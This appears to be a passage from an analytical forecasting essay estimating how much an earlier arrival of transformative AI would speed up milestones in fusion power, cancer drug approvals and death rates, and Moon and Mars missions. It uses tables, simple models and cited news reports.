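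The table gives these judgments as numbers. The shares are guesses, and the last two columns each show the part of the remaining time that AI could shorten, in percentage points.

| Work left before first grid electricity | Share of remaining time | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma experiments and control | 20% | 4 | 12 |
| Plant and magnet design | 15% | 8 | 13 |
| Materials and fuel tests | 20% | 2 | 8 |
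| Licensing and grid connection | 10% | 2 | 6 |
| Construction | 25% | 2 | 6 |
| Getting the plant to run steadily | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100% | 20 | 50 |

The accelerable share, f, is therefore between 20 and 50 percent. Design makes up the largest part of the low estimate, 8 of the 20 points, because AI already does that kind of work well. The high estimate also assumes that AI replaces many plasma experiments and makes some materials tests unnecessary.

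### Money from data centers

AI already affects fusion through its demand for power. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from Helion, and Google will take half of the output of CFS's first plant. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, 69 percent more than the year before. Companies in the industry survey named funding as their main short-term challenge (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). More money could therefore bring fusion power sooner even if AI contributed nothing to the research. For example, paying for a second test rig would save a year if it allowed two year-long tests to run at the same time.

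Perlado and a colleague, Pedro Velarde, attribute the surge in private investment to NIF's success in 2022, although both say data centers have increased interest since. The 2040 baseline should already account for the money raised so far, so a forecaster should adjust it for funding only if the AI news implies further investment in fusion.

### Testing Chris Wright's prediction

In September 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the BBC that with AI and the work of American laboratories and companies, people would know several ways to harness fusion within five years. He expected fusion power on the grid in eight to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2040.

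The five-year claim is hard to score because Wright didn't define what it means to know how to harness fusion. If SPARC reaches plasma gain in 2027 and Pacific Fusion meets its 2030 target, Wright could reasonably claim to have been right. But that would be weak evidence of AI's effect on fusion, because SPARC depends mainly on superconducting magnets that CFS had shown to work by 2024 and on decades of tokamak experiments.

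The grid forecast is plausible for a single plant. The forecaster's baseline gives it about an even chance by 2040. Wright was much more confident. Bloomberg's *Fusion Power Possible in Eight Years, US Energy Chief Says* (2025) reports that he told Bloomberg Television a wait of more than 15 years would be very surprising. The forecaster would have to move the whole forecast ten years earlier to give fusion even a 75 percent chance by 2040. The BBC understood Wright to mean grids around the world, which would need many plants. ABC Color puts large-scale deployment between 2040 and 2050.

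### If AI arrives three years earlier: first grid electricity

Suppose the forecaster moves the expected arrival of transformative AI from the start of 2033 to the start of 2030. Before this change, the forecaster's median date for fusion's first grid electricity was the start of 2040. Assume that AI makes a share f of the work ten times faster, that this work is spread evenly over the project, and that fusion gets no extra money because of the new AI forecast. The pass-through is then 0.18 if f is 20 percent and 0.45 if f is 50 percent.

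The median moves about six months earlier, to mid-2039, with the low f and about 16 months earlier, to August 2038, with the high f. The chance of fusion by 2040 would rise from 50 percent in the forecaster's original distribution to between 53 and 57 percent. The 10 percent chance of fusion by 2032 should hardly change, because a plant that opens that soon will be nearly finished when AI arrives.

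The result depends mostly on f. If AI made its share of the work 100 times faster instead of 10, the shifts would grow only to 7 and 18 months. The order of the work also matters. If engineers would otherwise spend 2030 to 2032 designing the plant, early AI could save up to 2.3 years. If they would spend those years building it, as CFS plans to, the saving is between 3 and 8 months. A forecaster could improve this estimate by finding out what the leading companies expect to be doing in 2030.

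### If AI arrives three years earlier: 10 percent of world energy

The world uses energy at an average rate of roughly 20 terawatts, so 10 percent is 2 terawatts. Supplying that would take 5,000 fusion plants of 400 megawatts each, running all the time. Going from one plant to 5,000 takes just over 12 doublings. If the number of plants doubles every three years, this growth takes 37 years, so if the first plant starts running in 2040, fusion supplies 10 percent of the world's energy in 2077.

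Robots and AI-run factories could shorten this stage. Assume that they become available in 2045, or in 2042 if AI comes three years earlier, and that they make their share of the remaining work, f, ten times faster. That share might be as low as 10 percent if shortages of materials, tritium and building sites set the pace, or as high as 70 percent if robots build most of the plants and the factories that supply them. The date of the first plant also moves by the six or 16 months already calculated.

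| Milestone | f | Date before the news | Date after the news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid electricity | 20% | Start of 2040 | Mid-2039 | 6 months |
| First grid electricity | 50% | Start of 2040 | August 2038 | 16 months |
| 10% of world energy | 10% | Early 2074 | Spring 2073 | 9 months |
| 10% of world energy | 70% | Late 2056 | Mid-2054 | 2.4 years |

Here too, f matters most. Raising it from 10 to 70 percent moves the pre-news forecast by 17 years, while the news moves the forecast by less than two and a half years. Someone who made a forecast for 2077 without considering robots may need to change it by decades, but that would correct an old omission rather than respond to AI arriving three years sooner.

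The change also depends on whether robots, like AI, arrive earlier. If they still arrive in 2045, the milestone moves by only about six months with either value of f. The definition of the milestone can affect its date more than the news about AI does. ARC would produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power to generate 400 megawatts of electricity. If heat counts as energy supplied, about 1,800 plants would be enough, and the date without robots would be more than four years earlier.

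These dates assume that people will still want fusion by then, which they may not if robots can expand solar power as fast as Binder estimated. AI might also raise the world's energy use. If energy use doubled, supplying a tenth of it would require twice as many fusion plants, which would take another three years at the original pace. Early AI could therefore make a first fusion plant more likely but reduce the chance that fusion ever supplies a tenth of the world's energy.

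## Cancer treatments

A cure for cancer has no obvious first milestone comparable to a fusion plant selling electricity. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* defines cancer as a group of diseases in which abnormal cells grow and spread out of control. In the United States, five-year survival is 98 percent for prostate cancer and 13 percent for pancreatic cancer. Standard treatments often fail partly because tumors of the same type differ between patients and cells differ within a single tumor, according to *Artificial intelligence in oncology drug development and management*. Progress therefore comes one cancer at a time. Between July and September 2026, the FDA approved new treatments for cancers of the breast, lung and pancreas, among others, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026).

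Chris Wright's prediction about cancer is as hard to score as his five-year claim about fusion. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI could help turn "most cancers" into "manageable conditions" in five or eight years. But 70 percent of Americans with cancer already survive at least five years, so one could argue that most cancers are manageable now. These three milestones are easier to score.

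| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The FDA approves a cancer drug for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule | No approval yet |
| The American Cancer Society reports five-year survival of 75% for all cancers combined | 70% |
| The US cancer death rate falls to half its 2023 level | 34% below its 1991 peak in 2023 |

The approval milestone is strict because AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* finds no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered".

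### Current trends in deaths and survival

The age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by an average of 1.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. At that pace it would take 46 years to halve, which puts the death-rate milestone in 2069.

New drugs account for only part of this decline. The National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation* (2025) attributes it largely to fewer people getting lung cancer and other smoking-related cancers. Cancers linked to obesity have become more common, according to the American Hospital Association's *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates*. A forecaster who extends the 1.5 percent trend to 2069 therefore assumes that better treatment will keep death rates falling as the benefits of past declines in smoking run out.

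Survival has improved most for some of the deadliest cancers. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) reports that since the mid-1990s, five-year survival has risen from 32 to 62 percent for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 2 to 10 percent for lung cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body. For all cancers combined, it has risen from 63 to 70 percent, about a third of a percentage point a year. At that rate, five-year survival will reach 75 percent for people diagnosed around 2034, and that figure will be published in about 2042.

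### Why survival statistics lag behind treatments

The eight-year gap comes from the way researchers measure survival. They compare cancer patients with people of the same age, race and sex in the general population. A figure of 70 percent means patients were 70 percent as likely as their peers to be alive five years after diagnosis. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) announced the 70 percent figure in January. It covers people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021 and followed through 2022.

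Suppose a new treatment reaches everyone with cancer at the start of 2030 and raises five-year survival from 70 to 77 percent. On the same schedule, the January 2036 report would cover diagnoses from 2025 to 2031. Only patients diagnosed in the last two of those seven years would have had the treatment from the start, so they would raise the reported figure by no more than about 2 points. The full 7 points would not appear until January 2041, in the first report to cover only people diagnosed in 2030 or later. Faster data processing could remove some of this delay, but people diagnosed in 2030 can't become five-year survivors before 2035.

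Five-year survival can also rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a patient would have died four years after diagnosis. If a new scan finds the tumor two years earlier, that patient counts as a five-year survivor even if the date of death stays the same. This is one reason the American Cancer Society considers death rates the best measure of progress. Death rates also change sooner, because a drug that keeps existing patients alive lowers the number of deaths that year.

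### From target to approval

To make a new cancer drug, a company chooses a target, usually a protein that tumor cells depend on, and designs a molecule that acts on it. It then tests the molecule in animals, runs three phases of trials in people and applies for approval. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases take an average of 10.8 years for cancer drugs. With the other steps, the project might take 16 years. The division into steps and how much AI could speed up each one are guesses.

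| Step | Years without AI | AI could speed up (low) | AI could speed up (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Animal tests and permission to start trials | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Recruiting patients | 4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Treating patients and following their progress | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Analysis and gaps between trials | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Writing the application and FDA review | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
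| Total | 16 | 3.2 | 8 |

The accelerable share, f, is therefore 20 to 50 percent for the whole project, but most of the work that AI does best comes at the beginning. In April 2026 Insilico Medicine announced ISM0387, a candidate drug for solid tumors, including aggressive brain cancers. The company says it took under 12 months to get from designing the molecule to choosing it as a candidate (Khaleej Times, *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months*, 2026). By the time of the announcement, it had tested the drug only in the laboratory and in animals.

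AI might also shorten the gaps between trials, which grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) attributes such gaps to late decisions and poorly matched resources. AI could prepare the next trial's plan and paperwork by the time the previous results arrive.

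Recruiting patients is harder to speed up. The average time a trial needs to enroll its patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the volume of cancer trials. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but the average rose because they made up a larger share of all trials. AI can search medical records for eligible patients, but those patients still have to agree to take part, and there may be few of them for a rare cancer.

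Choosing the right patients could save more time than finding them faster. A trial that measures survival has to continue until enough patients have died to show a difference between the groups. With two equal groups, a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of deaths required is about:

31.4 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. A trial of a drug that lowers the death rate by 20 percent requires about 630 deaths, while a trial of one that halves it requires only 65. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in a fifth of patients and does nothing for the others. In a trial open to everyone, it lowers the death rate by about 10 percent, so the trial requires about 2,800 deaths. If AI could identify the patients who benefit, a trial limited to them would require only 65. The company would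 have to screen five patients for each one it enrolled, which is why pharmaphorum's *ASCO 2026 reshapes oncology trial design* warns that selecting patients by biological markers can fragment trials.

### How often cancer drugs fail

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) puts the success rate for cancer drugs from Phase I to approval at 4.7 percent for 2014 to 2023. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*, which covers 24,448 programs from 2005 to 2018, gives 3.3 percent. A much smaller study, *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs*, found that 27 of 261 drugs first tested in the United States, or 10.3 percent, had won approval. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Chancellor counts every combination of drug and disease, so a drug that fails in four cancers and succeeds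 in a fifth has a 20 percent success rate, while the smaller study would count it as one success.

Chancellor finds success rates across all diseases of 47 percent in Phase I, 28 percent in Phase II and 55 percent in Phase III. The Phase I rate has fallen from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to under 40 percent in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for early signs of effectiveness and drop drugs that show none. Dropping these drugs early lowers the Phase I rate but can save years of wasted trials. The 75 percent Phase I success rate that Roland reports for AI programs could therefore come from weaker screening instead of better molecules. But weaker screening should have led to more failures in Phase II, and Roland found no increase.

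### Surrogate endpoints and new rules

An endpoint is what a trial measures to decide whether a drug works. How long patients live is the most convincing endpoint for a cancer drug, but measuring it can take years. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign that researchers expect to predict survival, such as a shrinking tumor or a longer time before the tumor grows again. If half of untreated patients' tumors grow within 6 months, but half of untreated patients are still alive at 24 months, a trial that measures tumor growth could finish about 18 months sooner than one that measures survival.

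The FDA's accelerated approval program lets companies sell some drugs based on a surrogate while they run another trial to confirm the benefit. In 2024 the agency's advisers voted unanimously to accept a very sensitive test for leftover cancer cells as a surrogate in myeloma. This could save a lot of time because many myeloma patients now live more than five years. In 2025 the FDA also introduced vouchers intended to cut its review of selected drugs from about a year to one or two months.

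Regulators have also begun to write rules for AI. Singh describes draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on how companies can show that an AI model used to support an application is credible. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have since introduced ten principles for AI in drug development, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. Clear rules may make companies more willing to use AI in trials, but they don't shorten the time needed to follow patients.

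Surrogate endpoints can bring a drug's approval forward without reducing deaths. A drug may slow a tumor's growth but fail to extend life, for instance because its side effects cancel out the benefit. A forecaster should decide in advance whether accelerated approval counts toward a milestone, and should not assume that earlier approval means an earlier fall in the death rate.

### Could AI end most cancer within a decade?

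Amodei thinks powerful AI could cut both cancer deaths and new cases by 95 percent or more within five to ten years of its arrival, though some rare cancers might remain. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade.

Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and Amodei concludes that human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. On this view, AI would do the same work sooner. But at the recent official pace of 1.5 percent, a century of progress would cut the death rate by 78 percent, and a 95 percent cut would take about 200 years. Even at 2 percent it would take almost 150. Compressing a century of the present trend into a decade is therefore not enough to fulfill Amodei's prediction, which also requires treatments much better than the trend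 implies. He suggests drugs that stop tumors at their earliest stage and treatments matched to the genome of each patient's cancer.

The best-known skeptical reply comes from Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, the Center for Humane Technology's interview with her, introduces her as arguing that the promise of superintelligence curing cancer does not hold up under scrutiny. She thinks AI could still transform medicine if people build it the right way. The AI critic Gary Marcus disagrees with parts of an essay she wrote but, like her, rejects the idea that the right algorithm would solve cancer at once.

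Some skeptics argue that biology lacks the kind of data that made chatbots possible. Companies trained chatbots on billions of examples of human writing, but nobody has billions of detailed records of how tumors respond to treatment, and privacy laws make such records hard to collect. Amodei agrees that clear biological data are scarce, but he argues that AI could design experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new ways to measure cells, as well as analyze existing data.

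That would help with the early steps, but results from cells and animals are a poor guide to patients. Drugs normally look promising in the laboratory before they reach Phase II, yet 72 percent fail there. Until AI can predict those failures, human trials will remain the main source of the missing data. Skeptics can also point to Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backward). *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes it as the finding that the cost of developing a drug has doubled every nine years despite faster computers. However, those computers took over far fewer tasks than Amodei's AI would.

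The other main argument is that human trials are slow. Amodei replies that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks future drugs could get through the whole process in about a year.

The formula for trial deaths supports the first part of this reply, since a trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs to record about a tenth as many deaths as a trial of one that lowers it by 20 percent. The comparison with COVID is weaker, because vaccine trials finished quickly when many volunteers caught the virus within months, whereas some tumors take years to return. Trials would take longest for the drugs Amodei is most excited about, those that stop cancer at its earliest stage, because researchers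 would have to wait for tumors to appear in the comparison group. The trial of a drug that shrinks advanced tumors in almost every patient could come much closer to his one-year estimate.

Trey Ideker, a scientist quoted by Fortune, expects AI and large datasets to make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but says AI alone will not solve it. This seems a reasonable middle position, though it is no easier to score than Wright's.

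### When better odds matter more than speed

The time saved by a higher success rate depends on how many drugs companies test. Suppose companies start trials of one new drug a year for a particular cancer, each drug has a 5 percent chance of approval, and trials and review take 12 years. On average, the first success will be the 20th drug, which enters trials 19 years after the first drug, so patients wait 31 years. The table shows what happens if AI halves the length of trials or doubles the success rate.

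| Change | Average wait with 1 drug a year | Average wait with 20 drugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 years | 12.6 years |
| Trials and review take half as long | 25 years | 6.6 years |
| Success rate doubles to 10% | 21 years | 12.1 years |

For a neglected cancer with few candidate drugs, doubling the success rate saves more time than halving the length of trials. When companies are testing many drugs, one of the first will probably succeed anyway, so faster trials matter more.

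It is too early to say whether AI raises drug success rates enough to change forecasts for cancer treatments. PYMNTS reports that 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies advance from Phase II, compared with 29 percent across the industry. If the same improvement applied to cancer and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 4.7 to about 7.3 percent. But the data are limited, and Roland's comparison showed no such advantage.

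### If AI arrives three years earlier: a drug approval

As in the fusion example, suppose that the forecaster moves the arrival of transformative AI from the start of 2033 to the start of 2030, and that this AI makes its share of the work ten times faster. The milestone is the first FDA approval, including accelerated approval, of a cancer drug for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule. Biolojic Design received permission in November to begin Phase I trials of BD200, a cancer antibody that it created with AI (Biolojic Design, 2026). BD200 would not count, because scientists already knew its two targets well.

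A qualifying drug that entered trials at the start of 2027 would win approval around 2039 at the usual pace. The first approval will probably come sooner, since it will go to the fastest of several candidates and may rely on a surrogate endpoint. Suppose the forecaster's median is the start of 2036. A single candidate has about a 5 percent chance of success, but 20 independent candidates would have a 62 percent chance of at least one approval.

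Any drug that wins approval around 2036 will probably be in trials by 2030, so early AI can no longer speed up its design. Only the last 12 years of work in the 16-year schedule are relevant, and AI could speed up between 1.5 and 5 of them. The share it could speed up, f, is therefore 12.5 to 42 percent, and the pass-through is about 0.11 to 0.38. The median moves 4 to 14 months earlier, to between November 2034 and September 2035. Using f for the whole project would overstate the change by two or three months.

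A new drug that AI designed from scratch in 2030 would probably not overtake these candidates. Even with the high estimate, the 16-year project would take 8.8 years, so approval would come in late 2038. If Amodei is right that testing could take only about a year, the new drug could be approved by around 2032. In that case the milestone would depend almost entirely on when AI arrives and would move by nearly three years.

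### If AI arrives three years earlier: the death rate

For the death rate to fall to half its 2023 level, new treatments have to reach enough patients to change national statistics. The table compares three scenarios in which the rate keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year until AI-developed treatments are widely available, and then falls faster. The scenarios differ in how long the treatments take to arrive and how well they work. In the last row, AI speeds up progress tenfold, as Amodei expects.

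| Delay after AI arrives | Yearly fall after that | Date if AI comes in 2033 | Date if AI comes in 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | Early 2062 | Mid-2061 | 9 months |
| 10 years | 3% | Late 2055 | Early 2054 | 18 months |
| 3 years | 14% | Early 2039 | Mid-2036 | 2.7 years |

The time ratio, k, is the old yearly fall divided by the new one. In the middle row, k is 1.5/3, or 0.5, so the milestone moves by half of the three years. A longer delay makes the milestone later but doesn't alter the size of the change, as long as the delay is the same for both AI dates.

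The 2 percent row may be the most realistic if trials stay slow or many patients can't get the new drugs. AI could also help by diagnosing cancer earlier or persuading people to quit smoking. At least 40 percent of new cancers in American adults are potentially avoidable, according to the American Cancer Society, and prevention methods that already work need no new drug trials. But prevention also takes years to lower the death rate, because people who quit smoking today remain at higher risk for a long time.

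With a ten-year delay, moving AI from 2033 to 2030 would not change the date of the 75 percent survival milestone. The report due in about 2042 would cover people diagnosed from 2031 to 2037, and the new treatments would not reach patients until 2040.

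## Space milestones

Missions to Mars and the Moon need separate forecasts, because a spacecraft that misses its launch date for Mars has to wait about two years for another, while one going to the Moon doesn't. Most plans for both destinations now involve Starship, the giant reusable rocket that Elon Musk's company SpaceX is developing.

| Milestone | What counts | Latest target |
|---|---|---|
| People on the Moon again | Anyone, from any country, lands there alive | 2028 (NASA), before 2030 (China) |
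| Uncrewed Starship on Mars | It lands intact and sends back data | By about 2033 (Musk) |
| People on Mars | Someone lands there alive | 2031–2033 (Musk) |
| Self-sustaining settlement | Its people live for ten years without supplies from Earth | None |

The settlement milestone is the hardest to define. LatestLY's *Inside Musk’s SpaceX IPO Prospectus* reports that part of Musk's pay depends on a Mars colony of at least a million people. Population is easy to count, but a city of a million could still starve if supply ships stopped coming. MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* reports that NASA wants a long-term presence on the Moon by the mid-2030s, and a base that depends on deliveries would meet that goal. The ten-year test is arbitrary, but anyone could check it.

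### Schedules and past slips

NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, as Lada (2026) describes in *When will NASA launch Artemis III*. NASA had aimed for February, but hydrogen leaks and a helium problem delayed the launch. NASA now plans to practice docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 (Artemis III) and to land people on the Moon in 2028 (Artemis IV). SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander, and NASA will use whichever is ready first.

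Oversight officials already doubted the 2028 date in February, according to *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing* (Wattles, 2026). That month, SpaceX was planning to land a Starship on the Moon without a crew in March 2027, according to Eurocom's *SpaceX планира кацане на Луната през март 2027 г., отлага Марс* (2026). By October it expected to do so in late 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit*, so the date had slipped by about as many months as had passed.

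China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030, according to Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*. 24 Kanal's *Китай розкриває детальні плани польоту на Місяць* lists the steps: an uncrewed flight to China's space station in early 2027, an uncrewed Moon landing in 2028 and a full rehearsal in lunar orbit in 2029. China was vague about these dates until this autumn, so forecasters have little record of delays to judge it by. The crewed landing would have to follow the rehearsal within the same year, which leaves almost no room for delay.

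Traders on the prediction market Kalshi give NASA a 30 percent chance of landing astronauts by the end of 2028 and a 42 percent chance by the end of 2029, according to Thomas in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*. A landing by any country would meet the milestone, so a forecaster also has to account for China's chances. If China had a 40 percent chance by the end of 2029 and the two programs were independent, the chance of at least one landing by then would be 1 − 0.58 × 0.60, or 65 percent.

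Musk's dates for Mars have slipped the most. TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025) reports that in 2016 Musk planned a crewed flight for 2024, and that in 2022 he gave 2029 as the earliest likely date. In July 2026 he said five to seven years, which iXBT's *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе* (2026) describes as half of NASA's estimate. The expected wait has shrunk from eight years to about six over a decade. If it kept shrinking at that rate, people would reach Mars in about 2056. Three statements by one person are very little data, but they are a good reason not to use 2033, the end of Musk's latest range, as a median.

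The uncrewed mission has a similar history. Musk first aimed for 2022, then for the end of 2026. As late as January, ARY News' *SpaceX Mission Mars targets late 2026 for first uncrewed Starship landing* (2026) reported a plan to send up to five ships. In February SpaceX postponed its Mars plans to concentrate on the Moon. According to Zimmerman's *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (2026), Musk now hopes to start sending material to Mars within seven years.

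### What AI could shorten

Starship took ten years to get from Musk's first public plan to orbit (Andrew Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026. On the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower but lost the booster, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Before anyone can go to Mars, SpaceX still has to refuel a ship in orbit, land one on Mars and show that it can keep a crew alive for years.

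AI should help most with the work that engineers do on computers. It could simulate thousands of heat-shield designs, write and test flight software, and plan routes and tanker schedules. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites already detect and avoid possible collisions by themselves, according to *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026). Software can therefore make routine decisions in flight, but this doesn't show that AI speeds up rocket development.

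AI could also speed up the analysis of test flights. On the November flight, three newly released satellites carried cameras to inspect Starship's heat shield, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. AI might go through such images and the ship's sensor records in minutes. The last two flights were 46 days apart. If engineers spent two weeks on analysis before they could start preparing the next rocket, instant analysis would cut the gap to 32 days, but it might save no time if they were building the next rocket in the meantime.

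**Refueling.** Starship burns nearly all its propellant on the way to orbit, so tanker ships must fill a depot before a lander can leave for the Moon. Nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold propellant between two spacecraft (Space Daily, *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars*, 2026). SpaceX hopes to attempt its first transfer between ships in early 2027.

A member of NASA's safety panel estimated that each Moon landing would need about 22 tanker flights. Musk says six to eight, a number that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, calls Starship's "ultimate potential end state". At two launches a week, 22 flights would take roughly three months, according to Teslarati's *The Starship moon landing number NASA and Elon Musk can’t agree on*. At one launch every 46 days, they would take 2.8 years, with propellant boiling off throughout. AI could help by finding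 a design that needs fewer flights. Blue Origin's engineers have already designed a first landing that would use four launches and no refueling.

**Test vehicles.** In May, a Blue Origin New Glenn rocket exploded in a ground test and destroyed the company's Florida launch site, which put a cargo flight to the Moon on hold (KSL, *The most complicated launch campaign ever*). AI might have spotted the fault beforehand, but it can't quickly replace a launch site. Careful programs also fly more tests. China, for example, requires every crewed mission to be flown without a crew first (David 2026, *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*). Following that rule for Mars would add at least two years.

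**Life support and the journey.** The astronomer Chris Impey told TRT World that a crewed trip to Mars would last at least two years. The outward journey takes seven to nine months. Engineers can test several life-support systems at once, and can start before the rocket is ready, but a test that covers the whole trip would take at least two years.

**Budgets.** Each Artemis launch costs $2 billion to $4 billion, according to Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026). AI could lower design costs, but Congress still decides how many launches NASA can afford.

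For a crewed Mars mission, the accelerable share, f, might be 15 to 50 percent, though this range is a guess. The low figure assumes that test flights limit how fast the work can go, and the high figure assumes that AI makes some of those flights unnecessary. As in the fusion and cancer examples, suppose that AI makes its share of the work ten times faster and arrives at the start of 2030 instead of 2033. The mission would then be ready 5 to 16 months sooner.

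The same news should hardly change a forecast for a Moon landing, because NASA and China both plan to land before 2030. If the first landing would otherwise slip to the start of 2032, AI would have only two years to help and would bring the landing forward by 3 to 11 months.

### Launch windows to Mars

Earth orbits the Sun in about 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth laps Mars every 780 days, or roughly 26 months. A spacecraft needs the least fuel if it leaves when Mars will be in the right place on arrival, which happens once per lap. Each launch window lasts about a month, according to Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026), and the current one opened in November 2026. The table spaces the windows exactly 780 days apart, so the real dates may differ by some weeks.

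| Departure | Arrival after 7–9 months |
|---|---|
| Around New Year 2029 | Second half of 2029 |
| February 2031 | September–November 2031 |
| April 2033 | November 2033–January 2034 |
| June 2035 | January–March 2036 |
| July 2037 | February–April 2038 |

The chance that people will have landed on Mars by a given date should rise in steps because of launch windows. A crew is very unlikely to arrive between February 2034 and December 2035, so the chance of a landing by the end of 2034 should be nearly the same as the chance by the end of 2035. A ship could leave outside the launch window or fly faster, but it would need more propellant, which would require more tanker flights.

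If Musk's latest estimate means that people would land between mid-2031 and mid-2033, the launch windows would require the crew to leave in early 2031. That leaves one earlier window, around New Year 2029, for sending an uncrewed ship to demonstrate a landing.

Suppose AI makes a Mars mission ready 1.35 years (16 months) sooner, the top of the range above. A mission that would have been ready in December 2034 is then ready in August 2033, after the April 2033 launch window, so it still leaves in June 2035. A mission that would have been ready in May 2034 is ready in January 2033 and leaves in April 2033 instead of June 2035, a gain of 26 months.

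In general, the mission launches in an earlier window only if it would otherwise have waited at least 10 months for the next one. When the date is uncertain, the average gain is 26 months multiplied by the chance of launching in an earlier window.

| When the mission would have been ready | Chance of an earlier window | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any time between two windows, all equally likely | 62% | 16 months |
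| Within 12 months after a window | 100% | 26 months |
| Within 12 months before a window | 18% | 5 months |

In the first row, the average gain equals the time saved, as it would if ships could leave on any day. A forecaster whose estimate of the readiness date is uncertain by several years can therefore ignore the windows when estimating the average shift. The windows matter when the date is better known or the forecast is for a fixed deadline. If AI made the mission in the first row ready only 5 months sooner, its chance of catching an earlier window would fall to about 19 percent.

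### Data centers in orbit

AI also affects spaceflight by creating demand for rockets. On November 25 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites as an orbital data center called Starmind. SpaceX wants to launch the first on Starship in the third quarter of 2027. If the project goes ahead, it could lead to an earlier Mars mission, because frequent flights would give SpaceX more revenue, more practice and cheaper launches.

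Until launches are plentiful, however, satellites will compete with exploration for rockets. SpaceX also plans about 100,000 new Starlink satellites. Wall calculates that this network would take about 1,700 launches at 60 satellites per launch. Each satellite should last about five years, so just replacing old ones would take more than 330 launches a year. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and says SpaceX's goal for orbital data centers would need thousands. A Mars mission would need its tanker flights in the months before a launch window, which could delay satellites that earn money.

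The demand may never appear. Canales, a former employee of Viasat, which petitioned the FCC in the case, expects a pilot fleet at most because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. SpaceX itself warned investors that the data centers might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*. If they fail, Mars missions will face less competition for rockets, but SpaceX will have less reason to build so many.

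Orbital computing is a stronger reason to go to the Moon than to Mars. SpaceX wants to build factories on the Moon that make AI satellites, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow*, and Mars is too far away to be much use for that. AI could therefore lead to an earlier lunar base and a later Mars landing, at least while the same engineers work on both.

### The merger with xAI and competition for money

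SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) puts the deal at $1.25 trillion. In the third quarter, AI brought in $7.6 billion of revenue and the space division $1.8 billion, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). AI profits could eventually pay for a Mars mission, but the AI division has made large operating losses so far.

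For now, most of SpaceX's capital spending goes to AI, which accounted for $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion total that quarter (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). That left $3.2 billion for rockets, satellites and everything else. Starship may be getting at least as much as it would have without the merger, since some investors might have put money into SpaceX only because of AI. But news that AI will arrive sooner would make data centers look more profitable, and would probably shift more of the company's spending to them in the short run.

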